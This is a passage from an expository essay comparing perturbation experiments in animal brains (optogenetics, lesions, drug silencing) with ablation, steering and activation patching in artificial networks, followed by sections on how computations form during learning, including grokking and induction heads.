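Setting both parts to half strength can distinguish the two networks, while switching them fully on or off can't. More generally, Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. To establish a role, they recommend first stating the operation the part supposedly performs, then working out which quantities a perturbation should change, when it should change them, and which it should leave unchanged.

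### The tools in brains and in artificial networks

| Aim | In an animal | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a part | Destroy it (a lesion), or silence it for a while with a drug or light | Ablation: fix its activity at zero or at its average |
| Drive a part | Stimulate it with current or light | Steering: add a chosen direction to the activity |
| Give a part the activity it has in another situation | Rarely possible, and only roughly | Activation patching: copy the activity from another run |

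In optogenetics, experimenters give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump, so that light excites or silences them. To silence a whole area of cortex, they often excite its inhibitory neurons. They can also target a handful of individual cells with a laser beam shaped by a hologram.

Steering replaces the activity h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If adding a direction for politeness makes a model polite, the direction is enough to change the behaviour. But the model may normally produce politeness in some other way.

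Activation patching can test a more specific claim when researchers have an algorithm in mind. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first computes x + y and stores the result in some activity h. We run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace h with the value it has for a source input, (4, 0, 7). This is an interchange intervention. Without it, the output would be 6. With it, the prediction depends on what h carries:

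| What h carries | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 |

We don't need to know how h encodes the sum, because the value we insert is one that the network produced itself.

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, turns this into a definition. Let N be the network and M the proposed algorithm, with an intermediate variable S that corresponds to h. For every base input b and source input s, the two must agree:

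N(b; h ← h(s)) = M(b; S ← S(s))

The left side is the network's output for b when h is replaced by its value from the run on s, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The full definition covers every variable of the algorithm and swaps of several variables at once. In practice, researchers report the share of tested pairs for which the two sides agree. They also have to limit how h can map to S, because a flexible enough mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm.

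Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap when they replaced the 6-and-9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The swap produced the particular error that follows if the feature supplies the last digit of the sum, whereas an ablation would have shown only that the feature mattered.

### Pushing a mouse's brain along a line

Experimenters cannot copy the activity of thousands of neurons in an animal's brain from one moment to another. But if they have a model of the dynamics, they can stimulate a few cells and check whether the rest of the population responds as the model predicts.

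Some neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus control aggression in male mice. Stimulating them triggers attacks and silencing them prevents attacks, yet few are active specifically during an attack. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted a dynamical model to recordings of these neurons in six mice. They found one direction in which activity took more than 100 seconds to decay. Activity along this direction was low while a mouse sniffed an intruder, higher during mounting and highest during attack. This looked like a line attractor that stored how aggressive the mouse was, but another area could have generated the slow signal and passed it on.

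Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by stimulating the neurons directly. Their microscope required the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which prevented it from fighting, so they had it watch another mouse attack. The same kind of slow direction appeared. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to this direction did so during both fighting and watching.

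After the other mice had gone, the researchers stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to the slow direction, in two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them. In eight mice, activity along the line rose with each pulse and only partly decayed before the next, levelling off after the third. In seven mice, they instead stimulated five neurons that contributed to a faster direction. The activity left the line during each pulse and then returned to about where it had been. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons from outside both groups did not move the activity in either direction.

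In the most telling experiment, Vinograd and colleagues combined the two kinds of pulse, first moving the activity along the line and then pushing it off. The activity returned to its new position rather than its original one, which means that many points along the line are stable. An outside signal is unlikely to explain this result, because the fight was over and the experimenters chose when to deliver the pulses.

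The accumulation also appeared in slow-group neurons that the laser had not targeted, so it was not just a property of the stimulated cells. The researchers then stimulated one cell at a time to measure how strongly the slow neurons influenced one another. In mice where this influence was stronger, activity decayed more slowly while the mice watched a fight (r² = 0.87 in eight mice). The strength of the influence did not predict how fast the activity rose, which suggests that signals from outside drive the rise. But stimulation can't show whether the influence travels through direct synapses or partly through other areas.

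The long time constant is a clue to the mechanism. In the rank-one network, activity along the line has a time constant of τ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the strength of the feedback. If τ is 0.1 seconds, a time constant of 100 seconds requires ρ = 0.999, and an increase to 1.001 makes the activity grow without limit. If τ is 20 seconds, ρ need only be 0.8, and an increase to 0.802 changes the time constant from 100 to 101 seconds. Vinograd and colleagues also found evidence for slow signalling in simulations of spiking neurons. With the density of connections they had measured, synapses that acted for about 20 seconds could account for the results, but fast ones could not. They also report newer evidence that the line attractor depends on receptors for the peptides oxytocin or vasopressin, which would be consistent with such slow signalling.

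The stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the restrained mice. The experiment is strong evidence about how the activity moves, but it doesn't show that a mouse becomes more aggressive as its activity moves up the line. Experiments on another suspected line attractor did affect behaviour. Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (*Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, 2022) studied cells in the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, whose activity builds up as a mouse collects rewards. Mice chose between two spouts, one that gave a reward 90% of the time and one that gave it 10% of the time, and the better spout changed from time to time. Silencing the cells for two seconds when a reward arrived made the mice worse at adapting to the changes. This shows that later choices depend on these cells, but it doesn't establish that the position of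 the activity along a line affects those choices.

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) tested the counterpart line attractor in female mice during mating. The activity moves further along the line over successive contacts with the male, and the attractor disappears during the non-receptive part of the reproductive cycle. In three mice, the researchers briefly inhibited the network with light. The activity left the line and then returned to the nearest stable point, as predicted by a model fitted to data that excluded each stimulation period and the 20 seconds after it. The sample was small and the inhibition did not target chosen cells, but the mice were moving freely.

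Perturbations can also distinguish between line attractors that look identical in recordings. Neurons in a zebrafish's hindbrain hold its eyes in position, with one group on each side of the brain. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) showed that a family of models fits the known recordings. The models differ in how much each side excites itself and how much it inhibits the other. During normal eye movements the activity stays close to the line, where the models all make the same predictions, so the researchers used light to push it away. Briefly silencing one side moved the eyes towards the centre and left them there, but only if the fish had been looking towards that side. Exciting one side had the same effect when the fish had been looking towards the opposite side. Only a model with strong self-excitation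 and weak coupling between the sides explained all the results.

### Two copies of a plan

In the max(A, B) network, A and B back each other up because neither depends on the other. If B merely copied A, removing A would silence both. Experiments on the mouse motor cortex have found both arrangements.

A mouse feels a pole with its whiskers, waits more than a second, then licks left or right depending on where the pole was. During the wait, activity on both sides of the anterior lateral motor cortex predicts the coming lick. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced much of this area on one side for part of the wait. Afterwards, the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the correct lick. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres showed that each can maintain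 the plan alone, so an undisturbed side can restore the plan on the other.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, repeated the experiment in 39 mice while recording from both sides. In many mice, each side kept its plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side erased the plan on the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. The mice varied continuously between these extremes, and the plan recovered best when the undisturbed side was independent of the silenced one. Silencing one side lowered the share of correct licks only from 83.9% to 77.3%, but this is an average over mice that were organised differently.

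The difference depended on training and was not fixed by anatomy. These mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left. So the same perturbation can reveal a different organisation in an animal with different training.

*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* applies the same reasoning to two different regions. Briefly disturbing the superior colliculus left a lasting bias in the motor cortex, which suggests that the cortex can't restore the original choice by itself if activity in the colliculus has switched to the other one. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes an experiment in which motor cortex activity, after a disturbance, either returned to the original choice or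 switched to the other. We would expect this from two separate stable points, like those of the three-bit memory, but not from a line on which activity could stop anywhere.

### When silencing and destroying disagree

A zebra finch learns one song and repeats it with little variation. The timing of the song comes from an area called HVC, which receives excitation from a smaller area, Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. Within about 20 minutes, the birds were singing something like the babble of young finches. In five other birds, they destroyed Nif. When these birds sang again two days later, their songs were almost unchanged.

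The silencing experiment suggests that Nif is essential to the song, but the bird can apparently sing normally without it after a lesion. Otchy and colleagues first ruled out a leak of the drug into HVC by injecting it slightly closer to HVC, which had no effect. They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side in four birds. Activity in HVC fell at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC was back to normal by the third.

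Their explanation is that HVC needs excitation from Nif to work properly but doesn't get the pattern of the learned song from it. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold and the chain often stopped early. The chain recovered when the simulated neurons could adjust their thresholds, as real neurons can when their activity drops.

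Experiments in rats gave a similar result. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and silencing or stimulating their motor cortex ruined the timing. But trained rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform the task 5 to 10 days later, without any practice in between. The lack of practice makes relearning, the usual explanation for such recoveries, less likely.

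Temporary silencing can thus exaggerate what a part does, because it disturbs everything that relies on the part's input. A lesion can understate it, because the rest of the brain has time to adjust. The finch results show that the song can survive without Nif, but they don't rule out that Nif contributes to it in a healthy bird. The duration of a disturbance also seems to matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond pulses of light on Nif's nerve endings in HVC had no measurable effect on the songs of four birds.

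A recovered behaviour does not prove that the original mechanism has recovered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of finches. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

### Repairs inside a language model

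A language model can compensate for a loss much faster, within a single run and without any change to its weights. The max(A, B) network shows how, because

max(A, B) = A + relu(B − A)

Suppose one component outputs A and a later one outputs relu(B − A). When A and B are both 1, the later component outputs 0, so it looks useless in recordings. Ablating A by setting it to 0 makes the later component output 1, so the sum of the two outputs is unchanged.

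Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that language models often do something like this when a researcher ablates an attention head. The repair is usually partial, and Hu and colleagues point out that its size varies from one input to another. The repair doesn't always involve a backup. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to a step that rescales the model's activity to a standard size before the final output. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 units at right angles. Their total length is 5, so if the model rescales it to 1, the second component contributes 4/5, or 0.8. If we ablate the first component, the total length is 4 and the second contributes 4/4, or 1, so its influence grows without any mechanism that detects the loss.

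Self-repair makes the effect of an ablation ambiguous. If a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer and later components make up 1.5 when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.5. That drop is the right measure of how removing the head affects the whole model. To measure what the head normally contributes directly, researchers can hold the later components at their original activity, which gives the full 2.

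Removing parts in groups helps to expose backups. There are too many groups to try them all, so a search for the most damaging one, like that of Bushnaq and colleagues, is useful here too.

### Activity that never normally occurs

Suppose a unit's activity is always 9 or 11, depending on the input, and the next layer subtracts 10 to get −1 or 1. If we set the unit to zero, the next layer gets −10, a value that never occurred in training, and the output may collapse. The unit carries only one bit, but the ablation makes it look essential to everything the network does. Muscimol in Nif may have affected HVC in much the same way, by removing background excitation that the circuit relies on.

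Fixing the unit at its average, 10, avoids this problem, but the next layer then gets 0, which also never normally occurs. Copying in the unit's activity from a different input guarantees a realistic value for that unit. But if a second unit always matches it, changing only one of them still produces a combination that never normally occurs.

Patching along a direction can even create an effect out of nothing. Take two units, one of which is −1 or 1 depending on the input but has no influence on the output. The other is always 0 but would change the output if it ever became active. The activity is therefore (−1, 0) or (1, 0). We run the network on the first input and copy in only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second:

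(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The unit that was always silent is now active, and the output changes. In normal operation neither unit affects the output, so the patch wrongly suggests that the diagonal carries information the network uses. Patching both units completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. This is a reason to distrust a patch along a direction when patching the whole layer has no effect.

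Experimenters can guard against such errors by keeping perturbations close to natural activity and by running control perturbations that should have no effect. Vinograd and colleagues checked that the stimulated cells were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight, and they stimulated random cells as a control. In a language model, the equivalent control is to add a random direction of the same size. Repeating the test in another way also helps because, as Hu and colleagues note, the outcome of activation patching can depend on how the researcher altered the input and measured the effect. A result that appears only when the perturbation is very strong deserves less confidence.

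### Predicting the effect in advance

It is easy to explain a perturbation's effect after seeing it. Predicting the effect beforehand is a much harder test of a model, especially one that was never fitted to perturbed activity.

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) first applies this test to networks fitted to simulated circuits. Each circuit had two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons each. Signals went only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. On any trial, the two areas were either both active (a "hit") or both quiet, and the researchers built the two circuits to have almost identical average activity. Silencing B distinguishes the circuits because it can't affect A in the one-way circuit, whereas it lowered the share of hits by 3 percentage points in the other.

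They fitted two kinds of recurrent network to the undisturbed activity. In the standard kind, any unit could excite or inhibit any other. The second kind incorporated facts about cortex. Its units emitted spikes, each unit could only excite or only inhibit others (Dale's law), inhibitory units connected only within their own area, and the fitting favoured sparse connections between areas. They gave neither kind information about which circuit had the return connections.

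Sourmpis and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The models had 1,500 units, matched to neurons from six areas of cortex. In separate sessions, experimenters had silenced one area at a time during the touch, the wait that followed, or the response. The models had to predict how each silencing changed how often the mice licked.

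| Test | Standard network | Network with biological constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with undisturbed activity, mice | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Error in predicted change in hits, simulated circuits | 48.5 points | 7 points |
| Error in predicted change in licking, mice | 21 points | 16 points |

The standard network fitted undisturbed activity better but predicted the effects of perturbations worse, so choosing between the models by how well they reproduced recordings would have led to the wrong one. In the simulated circuits, the standard network even predicted a hit on every trial when B was silent.

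Sourmpis and colleagues removed one constraint at a time and found that Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement in predictions. Spikes helped little, and the preference for sparse connections had no clear benefit in the mice. Dale's law and local inhibition matter because the light silences an area by exciting its inhibitory neurons. In the standard network, units matched to those neurons may excite their neighbours or directly inhibit a distant area, so the prediction is wrong from the first step. Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that spikes would matter more for perturbations that depend on precise timing.

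An average error of 16 points is still large, and the constrained model underestimated the effect of silencing for three of the six areas. The perturbation data also existed before the researchers built the models, and it is harder to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* contains such a prediction for monkeys preparing to reach. If experimenters briefly silence the motor cortex, its activity should recover along the directions that affect the coming movement, but not along the others.

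Sourmpis and colleagues propose using their models to choose which neurons to stimulate. For small changes Δuᵢ in the input to the chosen neurons, the total movement Y of the mouse's jaw should change by approximately

ΔY = Σ (dY/duᵢ)·Δuᵢ

A fitted model gives each derivative dY/duᵢ immediately, while measuring one in an animal would take dozens of trials. In the experiments so far, which used another fitted network in place of a mouse, stimulating the 20 neurons with the largest derivatives increased the movement, and stimulating those with the most negative derivatives reduced it.

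## How does a computation form during learning?

Recordings, wiring diagrams and perturbations usually describe a network that has already learned its task. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that the trained network may be the wrong thing to explain. A programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can summarise. They concluded that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

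Lillicrap and Kording argue that some skills are hard to compress into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any small set leaves out a great deal that would improve play. Object recognition seems more like Go. They report that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand. They attribute the difficulty to the many facts about the world that no general principle implies. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children often hold them. A system that uses such facts about thousands of objects has to store them.

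Researchers have compact descriptions of some trained networks. Five frequencies and some trigonometry are enough to describe the addition network, the networks that classify reviews mostly count positive and negative words, and a model with 12,000 parameters can predict a V4 neuron's responses. But these are simple tasks or small parts of a system, where Lillicrap and Kording expected compact descriptions to work. They also acknowledged that someone might find a language that describes larger networks compactly.

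Knowing how a network learned isn't necessarily enough to understand it. The same training code can produce a network that adds or one that divides, depending on the data, so we can't work out how either network works from the code alone. Nanda and colleagues had the code for their addition network and still had to study its weights to discover that it used angles. To explain a computation, an account of learning has to predict what a network will learn, and when, from the training recipe and a manageable number of facts about the data.

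### A network whose learning we can solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived such predictions for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

y = W₂W₁x

Although such a network is equivalent to a single layer, its learning is still nonlinear, because the two tables of weights multiply each other.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. All the information the network can use is then in one table, Σ, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. We can write any such table as a sum of modes:

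Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern across the inputs, v, to a pattern across the outputs, u, and its singular value s is the strength of the link. If the inputs represent living things and the outputs represent their properties, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when ab = s. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, gives

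τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Time t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product p = ab follows

τ dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

and the solution is

p(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/p₀)

where p₀ is the starting value. Growth is slow at first because each weight grows in proportion to the other, and both are small. It then speeds up, and stops as p approaches s.

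Compare a strong mode, with s = 4, and a weak one, with s = 1. Both start at 0.001, and τ is 100.

| Passes through the data | Share of strong mode learned | Share of weak mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 98% | 2% |
| 300 | 100% | 29% |
| 400 | 100% | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 96% |

The total squared error falls from 17 to about 1 in the first 150 passes, changes little over the next 50, and is close to zero by pass 500. The same learning rule, with the same settings, produces both drops. A network without the hidden layer would learn 63% of each mode in the first 100 passes, so the stages arise because the hidden layer causes one weight to be multiplied by another.

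The solution is exact only for starting weights for which the modes don't compete. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that it also approximated learning well in linear networks with small random starting weights and in a network of tanh units that learned the same task. They expected its accuracy for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### Sudden success after slow progress

Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the pairs it had not seen rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It happened in this network only with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or a similar constraint.

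Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they could measure how much of it earlier versions of the network contained. Restricted loss is the error when they keep only the algorithm's five frequencies in the output. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies, which leaves mostly what the network has memorised.

| Phase | Passes | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
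|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The algorithm therefore formed gradually, over thousands of passes in which the network's answers to new sums hardly improved. A smooth change inside the network can produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose that for some unseen sum the algorithm scores the right answer 2 points above a wrong one, but leftover memorisation adds 3 points to the wrong one. As weight decay shrinks those 3 points, the network keeps getting the sum wrong until they fall below 2.

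*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls grokking the most complete demonstration of such progress measures. It also points out their main weakness, which is that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### What sets the timing

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked for such a prediction by training small networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked, after a time of roughly

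T ∝ D^(−2.04) · λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · H^(−0.27)

where D is the share of pairs used for training, λ the weight decay, η the learning rate and H the number of units per layer. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only a sixth. Weight decay also affected whether grokking happened at all. Nearly every network grokked with λ at 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. The formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, and it may not hold for other architectures or tasks.

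One candidate for the underlying cause is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that, for a given task and weight decay, networks grokked when their norm had fallen to almost the same value each time. When they held the norm fixed throughout training, networks grokked whatever its value, so no particular value is necessary, but raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they took to grok. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect because training soon restored the norm. As in the songbird's brain, brief and sustained disturbances can support different conclusions.

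The norm can't be the whole explanation. Truong and colleagues cite experiments in which networks grokked while their norm was rising. The effect that Truong and colleagues found themselves also changed when they added a layer that rescales activity.

Grokking doesn't require a new circuit. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the late stage of training for linear models, in which some combinations of weights have no effect on the training answers but cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay changes these combinations. In the simplest case it shrinks them by a fraction ηλ at each step, so they take about 1/(ηλ) steps to fall to 37% of their original size. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, that is 1,000 steps. Kim found the same scaling in modular addition, although Kataria's exponents are closer to −½ than to the −1 this scaling implies. *A Spectral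 Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that models with fixed features and networks that learn new ones share this scaling. The length of the delay is therefore not evidence for a particular mechanism, and researchers have to look inside the network to identify it.

### How language models learn to copy

The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences, is a more practical example of a computation that forms suddenly. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the head attends to "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again, and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Sally" is marked with "Aunt". A head in the second layer then attends to a word whose mark matches the current word.

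*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer with 19 effective parameters, three of which make up the induction head. When only those three were trained, the head emerged in much the same way, but slightly sooner. If each parameter is useful only when the others are present, like a and b in the linear network, we should expect a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

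Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when the rise begins. If each update of the weights uses B passages of C tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of updates needed is about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 32 passages per update, it is about 2,200 updates but 71 million tokens. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size to the formula did not improve it.

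Whether an induction head forms depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text in which they controlled how often the first word of an earlier pair recurred, and how often the second word then followed it again. When the second word followed only 10% of the time, no induction head formed, however often the first word recurred. When it followed at least 30% of the time, one formed even when only 10% of words recurred in this way.

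A network can change abruptly without an abrupt change in its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the examples that most strengthened them, and finds those examples spread evenly across training. It also reports that the heads kept developing when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the period when the heads normally appear.

Larger models can go through more than one transition during training, so researchers have to specify which one they mean. In models with about a billion active parameters, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that the set of induction heads reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens of one data set, but 20–23 billion of another. Differences in repetition may explain this gap, since Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the heads strengthen faster without changing when they began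 to form. Another change, in which much of the attention settles on the first token of the text, came 10 to 20 times later than the induction heads on the second data set. This change was abrupt in one model and gradual in another.

### Thousands of neurons over weeks of learning

Neuroscientists can now follow many of the same neurons while an animal learns, though they can't save copies of its brain at each stage of training. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) followed neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, as 11 mice learned. They imaged about 4,700 neurons per mouse in each session and could identify about 4,000 of them across sessions.

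The mice ran along one of two virtual corridors to get water, which was at a near place in one and a far place in the other. A pattern on the wall showed which, but it disappeared from view before the mouse reached the water. The corridors otherwise looked the same, and each had four identical grey stretches. To lick only in the right place, a mouse had to remember the pattern and know its own position in the corridor.

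At first the mice licked everywhere, then only at both reward places. Later they learned to stop once they had received water, and finally they licked only at the correct place. Each strategy gradually replaced the one before it, over about nine daily sessions.

The neural activity changed in stages too. In the first session, most mice had similar activity in all four grey stretches. By the third, activity clearly differed from one stretch to the next. Activity in the two corridors then diverged, usually first in the stretch before the far reward and later in the stretch before the near one. This order makes sense because a mouse in the far stretch already knows whether it received water earlier, whereas before the near reward it has only its memory of the pattern to tell the corridors apart. Activity in the two corridors stayed similar throughout learning at the beginning and end, where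 the mouse didn't need to distinguish them.

By the end, neural activity was nearly uncorrelated between places that looked the same but required different actions. Many neurons that had responded in both corridors now responded in only one. The mice could also reuse what they had learned. When Sun and colleagues replaced the wall patterns, three mice mastered the new ones in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the originals. Neural activity changed little outside the stretch with the new patterns.

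Sun and colleagues then trained several models on the same sequences of sights:

| Model | Separate patterns at the end | Same order of separation as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured causal graph | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network in which units compete | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with a local learning rule | Yes | No |
| LSTM or transformer with standard training | No | – |

The clone-structured causal graph gives each sight many possible internal states and learns which state tends to follow which. The LSTM and the transformer predicted the next sight accurately without separating the patterns, so good performance on the task doesn't require the representation found in the mice. Three of the models would have looked equally good if Sun and colleagues had recorded only trained animals, because the order of learning distinguished them. That order is an average, and some mice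 departed from it.

### Differences that appear only during learning

Learning can even distinguish networks that behave identically. Recall that nobody can tell from a unit's inputs and outputs whether a weak connection leads into it and a strong one out, or the reverse. Take two versions of the linear pathway y = abx, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with (10, 0.1). Both compute y = x. If the task changes to y = 2x, the equations for a and b give

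τ d(ab)/dt = (a² + b²)(2 − ab)

The sum a² + b² is 2 for the first pathway and 100.01 for the second, so the second starts learning 50 times as fast. Even observing how a pathway learns doesn't fully determine its weights, because a pathway with weights (0.1, 10) would learn exactly as the second one does.

*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) examines how rank-one recurrent networks learn. In the linear case, four numbers calculated from the weights determine everything the network does on its task. Six more have no effect on its current behaviour but influence how it learns. Ger and Barak built two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in the other six. The networks' activity and outputs matched, even with noise added to the input. Once training began, only one of them got stuck on a plateau.

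The hidden numbers, which do not affect a network's behaviour, can also preserve a trace of its earlier training. Ger and Barak trained pairs of identical nonlinear networks on different tasks, then trained both networks in each pair on a third task until their outputs matched. A classifier could still tell which task a network had learned first, but only from the hidden numbers. Ger and Barak suggest that neuroscientists who want to know what an animal's circuit learned in the past should examine synapses that do not affect its current behaviour. Their theory so far covers only rank-one networks trained by gradient descent.

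### The brain's unknown rule

That restriction is serious for neuroscience. When Ger and Barak retrained a linear network on its first task with plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values, leaving no trace of the second task. When they added noise to the training targets, the hidden numbers drifted. A modest change in the learning rule can therefore determine whether a network keeps a record of its past, and nobody knows the brain's learning rule in anything like this detail.

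Synapses change throughout the brain, and some strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Such a rule is local, meaning that it uses only the activity of the two neurons the synapse joins. In an artificial network, backpropagation supplies the information each connection needs to correct an error in the output. It is unclear how a synapse deep in the brain could get the information it needs to correct an error in the animal's behaviour. The spiking model that Sun and colleagues tested used a local rule and reached the right final patterns, but in the wrong order. The model that got the order right used a statistical procedure that nobody has shown neurons to carry out.

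The brain's recipe may not be short, either. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the genome limits it to about 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, but that limit is 750 megabytes, far more than 100 lines of code. Even with the full recipe, a neuroscientist would need to know the animal's experience, most of which goes unrecorded. I therefore think the case for studying learning first is stronger for artificial networks than for the brains Lillicrap and Kording were writing about.

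### A physics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes that case for artificial networks. The theory, which the paper calls "learning mechanics", would predict overall properties of training, such as a network's error, rather than how every weight changes. The evidence includes solvable cases such as linear networks, simplifications that appear in very large networks, and regularities that hold across many architectures.

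One of those regularities concerns the curvature k of the error, which measures how sharply it bends in its steepest direction. During training with the full data set at every step, k typically rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, k levels off at about 200. Part of the reason can be seen with a single weight w and an error of ½kw². Each step changes w to (1 − ηk)w, so when ηk exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than the last. Theorists have also worked out how this overshooting pushes real networks back towards flatter regions, but not why the curvature rises to begin with.

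Researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the error still fell. The scale of a network's output can therefore determine whether training produces new features to reverse engineer.

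Simon and colleagues see circuit-level research as the biology of deep learning and their own programme as its physics. They consider interpretability still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, but accept that a mathematical theory of training would not explain what a feature means. Researchers could use such a theory to test common assumptions in interpretability, such as that features are directions in activity space and that only a few matter for any one input. The theory might also explain why circuits form, and researchers could use it to examine hypotheses about training such as Cammarata's recursive generalization.

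Sceptics object that decades of work have not produced such a theory, and that the solvable cases are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had successful networks to measure, and that partial theories are already useful. For example, these theories let engineers choose a learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. A language model's error falls as a power law in its size, training data and compute, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

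## Do different networks reach the same solution?

A theory of training might one day predict which mechanism a network will learn, but for now researchers have to compare trained networks. Mante and colleagues studied an artificial network to learn about the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which only makes sense if networks that face the same task tend to solve it in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition would likewise be of little general use if the next network trained on the same task solved it differently. Whether two networks have the same solution also depends on what is compared, because networks that behave alike can have different dynamics, and the same dynamics can arise from different weights.

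### Twenty million circuits for one rhythm

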